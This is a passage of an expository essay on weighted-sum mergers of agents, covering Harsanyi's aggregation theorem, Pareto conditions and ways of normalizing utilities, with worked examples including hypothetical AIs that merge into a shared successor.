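# Weighted-sum mergers of agents, and whether a small weight buys any resources

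## What is being merged, and what would it mean for a small weight to buy something?

A merger of agents replaces several decision-makers, each with its own goals, with one that acts for all of them. The merged agent usually maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, where a party's utility is a number that measures how much it prefers an outcome. The agent multiplies each utility by a weight, adds the results, and chooses whatever makes the total largest. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under fairly mild conditions, a coherent merged agent that respects its members' unanimous preferences has to work this way. The parties may be separate agents or several values inside one mind, such as a person's concern for her own comfort and her concern for strangers.

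Often one party to a weighted-sum merger has far less weight than another. The merger has no rule that gives a party with a weight of one percent about one percent of whatever the merged agent controls. Working out what that party does get requires a few ideas from decision theory and economics.

### Agents that maximize expected utility

An expected-utility agent ranks uncertain options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry but encumbered, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to walking dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.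 If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. A utility function therefore has to represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

Choices between gambles reveal those gaps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveler prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both sets of utilities represent the same preferences, as does any other set made by multiplying all the utilities by one positive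 number and adding the same constant to each.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a scale exists for every agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** when B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
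- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference between them.

Real people violate independence in some well-known experiments, so the theory describes an ideal of coherent choice more than it describes ordinary behavior.

Rescaling a utility is harmless for a single agent, but it causes trouble when two agents' utilities are added. Multiplying one utility by 4 quadruples its contribution to the sum, so a weight has a definite meaning only after someone has set the scale of each utility. The agents' choices don't supply a common unit. Two travelers could give identical answers about every lottery even if one thinks the three cities range from a living hell to a dream come true and the other finds them all more or less bad.

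### Unanimity and the Pareto frontier

The Pareto condition ties a merged agent to its members by requiring it to prefer one option to another whenever all of them do. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) gives a numerical example. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in those ecosystems, even if most wildlife habitats disappear. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning a struggle for control, so the struggle is worth 50 to each. But they could agree to remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60. Both sides therefore prefer the deal to the struggle, so a merged agent that meets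 the Pareto condition must too.

Each possible outcome can be plotted as a point on a graph of the ecologists' utility against the welfarists'. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no member can gain without another losing. In Tomasik's example, it bows outward beyond the straight line joining the two total victories, which is why a deal can beat the gamble. But the two total victories are also on the frontier. If the welfarists have 100 and the ecologists have 0, any gain for the ecologists must come at the welfarists' expense. So the Pareto condition rules out waste but still allows one party to get nothing.

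### Why merge instead of fighting or trading?

The *values handshakes* page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, takes its example from the writer Scott Alexander. One superintelligent AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another, from a different galaxy, wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war between them could destroy the loser, would divert material into weapons, and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. If both can predict the result, they also wouldn't need to fight to find out who would win. Tomasik credits the political scientist James Fearon with the same point about states, that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects each side's chance of winning.

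A settlement can be a treaty that divides the territory, but each side may then hold material that better suits the other's purposes. The two sides could trade, but Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, lists the costs of trading as bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing good deals because one side knows things that the other does not. Companies sometimes avoid these costs by merging, but a merged company still has agency costs, which arise because managers and employees have aims of their own. Dai suggests that AIs could avoid both kinds of cost by building a new AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, checking its design once, during construction, and giving it all their information and physical assets.

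Merging may not be so easy. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AIs may well have no explicit utility functions to combine, and compares AIs coordinating by reading each other's source code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* expects AIs to merge easily in general, but notes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. These objections are about whether mergers will happen, and don't address what a party would get from one.

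Alexander's two AIs, with odds of 60 to 40, create a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix", which fixes the proportions of the output. Dai's successor maximizes a weighted average of utilities. This fixes only the weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 don't necessarily produce a 60-40 mix.

The parties to Dai's merger also hand over all their assets, so each party's only remaining claim on resources is its term in the sum. A trader who owns one percent of the world's resources, by contrast, still owns them if every negotiation fails.

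### Several values in one mind

The same mathematics applies to a single agent with more than one concern. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that several rankings represent a person's psychology better than one: a ranking for narrow self-interest, another that includes sympathy for others, and another for commitments that may conflict with both. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how people with different moral views might shape the long-term future, likewise treats most people as having both self-interested and altruistic preferences, which compete for the same income. If such a person chooses coherently and never turns down an option that is better according to all her values, we can describe her as a merged agent whose members are her values.

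The comparison has limits. Values inside a mind never had separate assets, and their weights reflect how much the person cares about each thing, not a bargain or threat of war. A slight concern also has no earlier position to fall back on if it fares badly. But once the weights are set, the problem of dividing resources is the same, so "value" can refer to either kind of party.

### A model with two values

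Two values are enough to pose the problem. Call the one with the small weight the minor value and the one with the large weight the major value. The merged agent controls a stock of R units of some resource, which could be money, land, energy or galaxies. It spends x units on the minor value, whose utility is V(x), and the remaining R − x on the major value, whose utility is U(R − x). With a weight w on the minor value and 1 − w on the major one, the merged agent chooses x, anywhere from 0 to R, to maximize

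w·V(x) + (1 − w)·U(R − x).

For example, if R = 100 and w = 0.01, the agent divides 100 units, weighting the minor value's utility at 1 percent and the major value's at 99 percent. The model is deliberately simple, with one kind of resource, no uncertainty and no passage of time, and each unit serves only one of the two values.

What the agent does with a unit of resources depends on marginal utility, the extra utility from one more small unit. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the marginal utility of money falls as a person gets richer. He thought a rich man, but not a pauper, would be sensible to pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The marginal utility of the minor value at x is V′(x), the slope of its utility curve at that point.

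Utility curves come in four basic shapes:

- **Linear** utility rises in proportion to resources, so marginal utility is constant. A charity that counts only the meals it serves, and pays the same price for each, gets twice as much of what it wants from twice the budget.
- **Concave** utility rises ever more slowly. The first bedroom in a house matters a great deal to its owner, the fifth much less, though a sixth would still be of some use.
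- **Satiable** utility stops rising at a limit. A patient who needs one course of antibiotics gains nothing from a second. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups, and has no use for a universe full of them.
- **Convex** utility rises ever faster. To some collectors each new stamp in a series is worth more than the last, because it brings the complete set closer. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size.

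The table gives a formula for each shape when R = 100, scaled so that the whole stock is worth 100.

| Shape | Example of V(x) | Utility of 5 units | Utility of 50 units | Utility of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Concave | 10√x | 22.4 | 70.7 | 100 |
| Satiable | 20x up to x = 5, then 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Convex | x²/100 | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |

The column for 50 units also shows which agents would want to settle a conflict by splitting the stock. An even chance of winning all 100 units has an expected utility of 50 in every row. Agents with concave or satiable values therefore prefer a certain half, an agent with linear values is indifferent, and an agent with convex values would rather gamble. Tomasik draws the same conclusion about his agent with quadratic values, and thinks such agents are rare.

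A corner solution is an optimum at which one party receives nothing (x = 0 or x = R). For example, if two filling stations across the road from each other sell the same fuel at slightly different prices, a driver who cares only about fuel and money fills the whole tank at the cheaper one, however small the difference. By contrast, someone buying bread and butter usually buys some of each, because the more bread she has, the more she wants butter to put on it.

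### Weight, resources and satisfaction

Discussions of small weights often run together three separate things: having a positive weight, receiving resources, and being satisfied with what one receives.

Any weight w greater than zero makes the merged agent favor the minor value whenever doing so doesn't reduce the major value. A family that chooses apartments mainly by rent but cares slightly about the view will take the better view when two rents are equal. If the better view costs another fifty dollars a month, the family may go without it, even though it cares about the view just as much. So a value can have a positive weight, and even break ties, without the agent spending any resources on it.

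A value receives resources when x is greater than zero, but how much they help depends on the shape of V. Five units out of 100 bring the satiable value in the table to its maximum, the linear value to 5 percent of its maximum, and the convex value to 0.25 percent. Forethought describes a future in which people with common-sense ideals get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, get all the other reachable galaxies. The first group has a tiny share of the whole, yet both groups get close to the best future they could have. A value may even do well at x = 0 if pursuing the major value happens to satisfy it too, but the bare model leaves this out.

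A merged agent divides a stock R between two utility functions, U and V, whose scales are fixed. The weight w on V is positive but close to zero, and V receives the amount x* that maximizes w·V(x) + (1 − w)·U(R − x). As R grows, is x* zero, a fixed amount, a constant share of R, or everything that would add nothing to U? If x* is greater than zero, how close does V(x*) come to V(R), the highest value V could reach?

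## Why must a coherent merged agent maximize a weighted sum?

Suppose a merged agent always gives the minor value a quarter of its resources. This rule has a defect that appears only under uncertainty. Let the major value's utility be linear, at one point per unit, and the minor value's be concave, at 10√x for x units. The stock will be either 100 or 400 units, with equal probability. Under the rule, the minor value gets 25 or 100 units, for an expected utility of 75, and the major value gets 75 or 300, for an expected utility of 187.5. Giving the minor value 57 units in either case would raise its expected utility to about 75.5 and the major value's to 193, so both members would prefer this to the rule before they know the size of the stock.

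Harsanyi's theorem generalizes the example. Among coherent agents, only those that maximize a weighted sum respect all their members' unanimous preferences about gambles. Harsanyi's interest in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) was ethics. Utilitarians hold that the good is the sum of everyone's well-being, but according to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), Mill and Sidgwick had taken the summing for granted.

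### The theorem

The theorem has three premises:

- Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each member maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
- The merged agent's preferences satisfy the same conditions, and it agrees with the members about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- Whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the merged agent is indifferent too. This version of the Pareto condition has the name Pareto indifference.

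It follows that the merged agent's utility M is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice:

M = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + c.

The theorem depends on the members agreeing about probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that it fails when they start with different beliefs.

### A proof for two members

Call the major value's utility U and the minor value's V. For an expected-utility agent, a coin toss between two lotteries is worth the average of what the lotteries are worth. More generally, if λ is the probability of getting lottery p rather than lottery q, then

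U(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q).

V and M obey the same equation, because all three parties maximize expected utility and use the same probabilities.

If two lotteries have the same expected utility for the major value and the same expected utility for the minor value, both members are indifferent between them, so the merged agent must be too. For any lottery p, M(p) therefore depends only on U(p) and V(p), so we can write M(p) = f(U(p), V(p)) for some function f. The merged agent can't have a preference of its own, such as for tidy outcomes or equal shares, beyond what its members already want.

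It remains to show that f is a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do this by handing out fruit to two people, and their argument also works for a stock of resources. Set each member's utility to 0 if it gets nothing and to 1 if it gets the whole stock, and set M to 0 for the case in which neither gets anything. Take any division of the stock, and let u and v be the utilities that it gives to the major and the minor value. The merged agent could face a choice between two gambles on a fair coin:

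- On heads it carries out the division, and on tails it destroys the whole stock.
- On heads it gives the major value its part and destroys the rest, and on tails it gives the minor value its part and destroys the rest.

The major value has an expected utility of u/2 under both gambles, and the minor value has v/2 under both. For example, if the major value is linear and gets 75 units out of 100, while the minor value has the square-root curve and gets 25, then u = 0.75 and v = 0.5, and the expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.25 whichever gamble the agent takes. Both members are indifferent, so the merged agent is indifferent as well. Hence ½f(u, v) = ½f(u, 0) + ½f(0, v), or

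f(u, v) = f(u, 0) + f(0, v).

By the major value, getting its part for certain is also exactly as good as a lottery that gives it the whole stock with probability u and otherwise nothing. If the minor value gets nothing in either case, the two options are equally good by that value too. So f(u, 0) = a·u, where a is the merged agent's utility when the major value has everything. By the same reasoning, f(0, v) = b·v, where b is the merged agent's utility when the minor value has everything. Combining these gives M = a·U + b·V. If a + b is positive, we can divide by it to make the weights sum to 1, and the minor value's weight w is then b/(a + b).

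This proof assumes that the agent can give each member its part without giving the other member anything. Harsanyi's proof needed a similar assumption, that the members' outcomes can recombine freely, but he did not state it until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit Resnik with noticing the missing assumption in 1983. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) instead needed only that the set of attainable utilities be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this.

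We can see why convexity is enough by plotting every lottery as a point in a room, with U and V as its coordinates on the floor and M as its height. Pareto indifference means that no point lies directly above another. A convex set with this property must lie in a plane, usually a tilted one, and the slopes of the plane are the weights.

Rejecting the conclusion requires giving up a premise. One can deny that the merged agent should maximize expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer can never prefer a fair coin toss to both of its possible results, and it can't produce Nash's solution to bargaining problems, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. One can also respect unanimity about final outcomes but not about gambles. In the example with the uncertain stock, the members agree on 57 units only before they know the size of the stock.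 If it turns out to be 400, the minor value would have done better with a quarter of the stock, and if it turns out to be 100, the major value would have done better had the minor value received a quarter.

Some moral philosophers think that these later complaints should outweigh the earlier agreement. That view seems harder to defend for a merger, because the parties design the merged agent before they know what it will face, and at that point they would all prefer a different design.

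### What the Pareto condition does to the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. An agent that maximizes U − V is indifferent whenever both members are, but it would spend resources to reduce V, the minor value. Stronger versions of the condition rule out negative weights. De Meyer and Mongin worked out which signs the weights can have under each version.

| Condition | What the merged agent must do | Weights |
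|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent whenever all members are | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | Like A at least as much as B whenever all members do | Zero or positive |
| Weak Pareto | Prefer A to B whenever all members do | Zero or positive, and not all zero, if there is at least one such pair |
| Strong Pareto | Satisfy semistrong Pareto, and prefer A to B if in addition some member prefers A | All positive |

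The proviso for weak Pareto is necessary. Suppose one member wants a room as warm as possible and the other wants it as cold as possible. They never both prefer one option to another, so a merged agent that cares only about the wallpaper satisfies weak Pareto, even though its utility function is not a weighted sum of theirs.

Weak Pareto also permits M = U, which gives the minor value a weight of zero. Strong Pareto rules this out because it requires the agent to choose what is better on the minor value whenever the options are equal on the major value. The family meets this requirement by taking the better view when two rents are equal. Of the four conditions, only strong Pareto guarantees the minor value a positive weight.

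These conditions all cover gambles as well as sure outcomes, which is easy to overlook. An apparent counterexample from a forum discussion of the theorem can be recast as a choice of holiday. Alice wants the sea, Bob wants mountains, and Charlie would rather go anywhere than stay at home.

| | Home | Mountains | Beach | Mountainous coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
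| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposed merged agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only preference that all three share among these outcomes is for the mountainous coast over staying at home. The proposed agent shares it too, without giving anyone a sensible weight, but it violates unanimity when the choice is between gambles. A coin toss between the mountains and the beach is worth 0.5 to Alice, 0.5 to Bob and 1 to Charlie. A 10 percent chance of the mountainous coast, and otherwise staying at home, is worth 0.1 to each of them. All three prefer the toss, but the proposed agent prefers the second gamble, because it values the toss at 0 and the second gamble at 0.1.

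The proposed agent's utility is a weighted sum, equal in every column to Alice's utility plus Bob's minus Charlie's. It satisfies Pareto indifference but gives Charlie a negative weight. An agent that copied Charlie would do better, since it would never reverse a unanimous preference. But it would fail strong Pareto, because it would be indifferent between the beach and the mountainous coast even though Bob prefers the coast and nobody prefers the beach.

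The weights need not be unique. If two members have the same utility function, the merged agent can move weight from one to the other without changing any of its choices. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a condition called "independent prospects", which requires that for each member there are two lotteries that differ in value for that member and for nobody else. Under this condition, the weights are unique apart from a common factor. A merged agent that can destroy resources meets the condition, because destroying part of the minor value's share affects only the minor value. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights are. To do that, Peitler and Schlag need additional axioms, including one that treats all members alike.

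*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) considers a merged agent that respects unanimity only approximately. The agent may favor an option that every member likes no better than the alternative, as long as its own utilities for the two differ by at most ε. Its utility is then always within ε/2 of some weighted sum. This is reassuring about the theorem in general, but less so for a minor value. For example, an agent with utility M = U − 0.01V, where U and V both run from 0 to 1, slightly dislikes the success of the minor value V, yet it never violates unanimity by more than 0.01. So if we know only that an agent respects unanimity to within 0.01, we can't tell whether it gives a minor value a weight of about 1 percent, no weight, or a slightly negative one.

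### Weights that fit an outcome after the fact

Harsanyi's theorem is easily confused with the supporting-hyperplane theorem, a result from geometry. *A fungibility theorem*, a post about how an agent should combine its values, presents a version of the geometric result and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. In this version, suppose that for any two policies and any odds, some policy is at least as good, on every value, as a mixture of the two at those odds. Then every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the values, with nonnegative weights. According to *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020), economists have long known that this holds for any closed and convex set of attainable utilities.

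With two members, we can draw a straight line that touches the Pareto frontier at the chosen outcome and has every attainable outcome on or below it. The slope gives the weights. Under the earlier rule that gives the minor value a quarter of the stock, it gets 25 units from a stock of 100. One more small unit would add as much to the minor value's utility as it would take from the major value's, so the two weights must be equal. With a stock of 400, the minor value gets 100 units, and one more small unit would add only half as much to its utility as it would take from the major value's. The minor value's weight must then be twice the major value's, so w = 2/3.

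So an observer who sees only one division can always describe the agent as maximizing a weighted sum, even if the agent simply divided by four. The weights fit the outcome but don't show how the agent reached it, which might have been by treaty, custom or the roll of a die. They are also a poor guide to what the agent will do next. Given 400 units, an agent that gave both utilities equal weight would still allot the minor value 25, while the agent that divides by four would allot it 100.

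Harsanyi's weights, by contrast, are the same for every choice the merged agent makes, because his theorem assumes a coherent ranking of all lotteries, whereas the hyperplane result assumes only that one particular choice is efficient. The hyperplane result also gives constant weights if the members choose a complete policy at the start, which specifies what to do in every contingency. A single line then supports the whole policy, and its weights apply throughout. Critch and Russell state Harsanyi's theorem in this form. The quarter rule, judged as a policy for both stock sizes, isn't on the frontier, because a fixed 57 units is better for both members.

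The geometric weights have two other limitations. On a straight stretch of the frontier, one pair of weights fits every point, so the weights don't determine the division. And some efficient outcomes fit only a weight of zero. For example, suppose the minor value has the curve 10√x and the major value gets all 100 units. The minor value's utility would rise at an unlimited rate as its resources increased from zero, so any positive weight would give it some resources.

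### Sen and Weymark's objection

In the best-known criticism of Harsanyi's theorem, Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but considered the result "primarily a representation theorem" (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility summarizes someone's preferences among gambles. The theorem doesn't show that this utility also measures how well the person's life is going.

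Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem by supposing that utility is the square root of well-being. Compare two people who have 5 units of well-being each with two people who have 10 and 0. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the sum of the utilities is about 4.5 for the equal pair and 3.2 for the unequal one. An agent that maximizes the sum of utilities will therefore favor the equal pair. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, rather than utilitarianism. The economist John Weymark argued that even the summing is a matter of convention. We could represent the same preferences with, say, the cubes of the original utilities, and the merged agent's formula would no longer be a plain sum.

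Harsanyi's defenders have answered in different ways. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the word "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Fleurbaey and Mongin instead begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. They show that if this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, the well-being numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. A critic can still reject the extension, for instance by denying that total well-being is the right guide to risky choices.

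For merging agents, most of this doesn't matter. Two AIs that build a common successor want it to act on their preferences, and they needn't care whether a paperclip maximizer has well-being that can be summed. A representation theorem gives them what they need because it establishes what form the successor's preferences must take. Weymark's point about convention also matters little here, since rewriting the formula with cubes would change the notation but none of the successor's choices.

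The merged agent has to use the utility curves revealed by its members' own choices among gambles. A member with a concave curve can't claim a linear one in the merger without misreporting what it wants.

One of Sen's complaints does carry over. As d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, nobody can determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply. The parties still have to agree on the scale of each utility before a weight of 0.01 means anything.

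### Members that can't compare every option

The theorem assumes that every member can rank any two lotteries. But someone who cares about wild places might be unable to say whether saving a reef or saving a forest is better, and still not consider them equally good. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) represents such a member by a set of utility functions. The member likes A at least as much as B only if every function in the set ranks A at least as high as B. This person's set might include one function that values a reef as much as three forests and another that values a forest as much as three reefs.

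Much of Harsanyi's result still holds. Under semistrong Pareto and a technical condition, the merged agent also has a set of utility functions (perhaps only one), each a weighted sum of functions from the members' sets, with weights that are zero or positive. Under Pareto indifference alone, the merged agent may count one of a member's functions positively and another of the same member's functions negatively. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, the merged utility is the first member's function, plus twice one of the second member's functions, minus another of that member's functions.

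This is awkward for a minor value, because its weight may not be a single number. Danan and colleagues describe a merged agent that gives the second member a weight of 1/4 under one of that member's utility functions and 3/4 under another, with no way to separate the choice of function from the choice of weight. A minor value could similarly have a weight of 0.001 under one interpretation and 0.05 under another.

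The merged agent can also be more decisive than its members. It might adopt the function that favors reefs and drop the one that favors forests, though the nature lover never chose between them. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, think this gives the merged agent too much freedom. Even if all the members have the same set of utility functions, the merged agent can discard most of the set. They add the condition that if no member considers A at least as good as B, the merged agent mustn't either. If there are two outcomes that every function of every member ranks the same way, this condition forces the merged agent to make some use of each combination of the members' functions.

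But this doesn't protect a minor value, because any weight in a combination can be zero, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. Suppose the major value has a single utility function U, and the merged agent maximizes U. That agent satisfies both semistrong Pareto and Kurata and Nakamura's condition, but the minor value has no influence on it.

### A positive weight without resources

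With complete preferences, strong Pareto gives the minor value a positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.01, the major value's weight is 0.99, and there are 100 units to divide between them. Both utilities are linear, with one point per unit. Moving a unit from the major value to the minor one adds 0.01 to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.99, so the merged agent gives all 100 units to the major value.

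In doing so it satisfies every premise of the theorem and also strong Pareto, since any gain for the minor value would mean a loss for the major value.

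## What makes a weight small?

In the last example, the minor value lost all 100 units because a unit was worth one point to either value. If a unit were worth 100 points to the minor value and the weights stayed the same, moving a unit to it would add 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the weighted sum and subtract only 0.99, so the merged agent would give it the whole stock. A value with a weight of 0.01 can therefore get none of the stock or all of it, depending on how many points a unit is worth to each value.

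### One merger, described twice

A merged agent that manages land might give its major value a weight of 0.999 and its minor value a weight of 0.001. The major value gets one point per tonne of grain, and the minor value gets one point per tree. The agent would then give up a tonne of grain for 1,000 trees but not for 998.

If we count the trees in thousands, the minor value's utility shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so its weight has to grow by the same factor to keep the agent's choices the same. The weights become 1 for trees and 0.999 for grain, or 0.50025 and 0.49975 after we divide by their sum. The agent still accepts 1,000 trees for a tonne of grain and refuses 998, but changing the unit has raised the minor value's weight from a tenth of a percent to slightly more than half.

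Multiplying V by 1,000 and dividing its weight by 1,000 leaves the product w·V unchanged, so every choice stays the same. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that if the weights stay fixed, we can add a different constant to each utility without changing any choice, but we must multiply all the utilities by the same positive number. So the claim that someone cares about strangers a thousandth as much as about herself is incomplete until we know what one unit of each concern is.

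### Three ways to fix the scale

A normalization is a rule for choosing those units. Three are common:

- **Range:** the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The normalized utility is (V − V_min)/(V_max − V_min).
- **Variance:** every utility gets the same spread across the options. The normalized utility is (V − V_mean)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.
- **Marginal utility at a reference point:** one more small unit of resources counts the same for every value at some chosen division x₀. The normalized utilities are V/V′(x₀) and U/U′(R − x₀).

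To compare them, we can use the satiable value from the earlier table as the minor value V. It gains 20 points from each of its first five units and nothing after that. The major value U gains one point per unit. The stock is 100 units, and the merged agent maximizes 0.05·V + 0.95·U. Each of the first five units adds 1 to the sum if it goes to the minor value and 0.95 if it goes to the major one, so the minor value gets five units, which is all it can use.

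We can restate this merger under each normalization by multiplying each value's weight by the size of its new unit, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Under variance normalization, 0.05 × 12.7 is about 0.63 and 0.95 × 28.9 is about 27.4, so the minor value's weight is about 0.023.

| Normalization | New unit of V | New unit of U | Weight on V in this merger | What V would get if the parties agreed on a weight of 0.03 |
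|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 points | 100 points | 0.05 | Nothing |
| Variance, all divisions equally likely | 12.7 points | 28.9 points | 0.023 | 5 units |
| Marginal utility at x = 0 | 20 points | 1 point | 0.51 | Nothing |

The column of weights describes one agent, whose minor value has a small weight under two normalizations and the larger weight under the third. The last column describes three different agents, each with a weight of 0.03.

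### Range normalization and its extremes

Range-normalized weights can be interpreted through choices. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, ask how much probability a planner would move from one member's best outcome to that member's worst in order to move a little probability from worst to best for another member. If nobody else is affected, this rate of exchange equals the ratio of the two members' range-normalized weights. For example, a merged agent with weights of 0.95 on a major value and 0.05 on a minor one would lower the major value's chance of its best outcome by one percentage point only if the minor value's chance of its best outcome rose by at least 19 points. An observer could learn this rate from the agent's choices without assigning any utilities.

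Several economists have also argued for giving everyone equal weight on this scale. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining rankings. Karni and Weymark (2024) add to Harsanyi's premises a requirement of impartiality between two people when their preferences are opposed and equally strong and everyone else is indifferent. Under these rules, a minor weight of 0.05 is a deliberate departure from equal treatment.

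But the scale depends entirely on the two extremes. Suppose the stock in the example grows from 100 units to 10,000. The major value's range grows to 10,000 points, while the minor value's range stays at 100. The agent still maximizes 0.05·V + 0.95·U and gives the minor value its five units, yet the range-normalized weight has fallen from 0.05 to about 0.0005. If the possible stock has no limit, U has no maximum, and no positive weight on this scale describes the agent. A logarithmic utility causes the same problem at the other end, because it falls without limit as resources approach zero.

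Outcomes that nobody can bring about can also distort the range. If a value depends heavily on whether the number of stars in the galaxy is odd, counting that preference widens the value's range and reduces its influence over everything else. Armstrong (2018), in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, avoids this by counting only the results of policies that the agent can follow. The range still depends as much on the worst policy as on the best. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he interprets a value's range as the most an agent with that value would give up to take control away from a nemesis trying to minimize it. This is an odd basis for a scale if no such nemesis exists.

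*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives an example in which a tiny weight determines the choice. The paper discusses people who are unsure which moral theory is right, so the weights are their degrees of belief. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family.

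By the absolutist theory, lying takes Sophie from the top of the scale to the bottom, a loss of 1. If the family has five members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them is worth 5 parts in 20 billion on the utilitarian scale. She must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million, since the expected loss from lying would still be about forty times the gain.

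### Variance depends on what counts as an option

MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance normalization because they think it gives each theory an "equal say". A theory that is indifferent between all options has no influence on a decision, and the further a theory's utilities are from indifference, the more influence it has. If this distance is measured in the ordinary geometric way, it is proportional to the standard deviation. Their conclusion is tentative, partly because other measures of distance lead to other normalizations. For example, measuring by the largest single gap leads back to the range.

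A standard deviation also requires a list of options and a probability for each. The table treats every division of the 100 units as equally likely. The satiable value is at its maximum utility in 95 percent of them, so its utility hardly varies, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes its first five units count for a lot. If we include only the divisions that give it between zero and five units, its weight in the same merger rises from 0.023 to 0.51.

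Duplicate options can change what the agent does. Suppose two values have equal weight after variance normalization and face plans A, B and C. One value assigns 100 to A and 0 to the others, and the other assigns 100 to C and 0 to the others. The two standard deviations are equal, so A and C tie. Now suppose plan A comes in eight ink colors, which make no difference to either value, so there are ten options. The standard deviations become 40 for the value that favors A and 30 for the one that favors C. Plan A now scores 100/40 = 2.5, and plan C scores 100/30, or about 3.3, so the agent chooses C. Armstrong considers this sensitivity to irrelevant details a serious worry, and notes that range normalization avoids it, though he finds that method simplistic.

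Normalizing afresh for each decision, using only the options at hand, would be worse than keeping one scale. When there are just two options, every utility that isn't indifferent ends up with the same gap between them, so the decision becomes a weighted vote that ignores how much is at stake. With two values, the major value decides every disagreement, even if its weight is only 0.51 and the result makes almost no difference to it. With three equally weighted values that rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in pairwise choices. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every normalization of this kind can produce such cycles. An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function, so the parties must choose the scale once and keep it.

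### Marginal utility and the reference point

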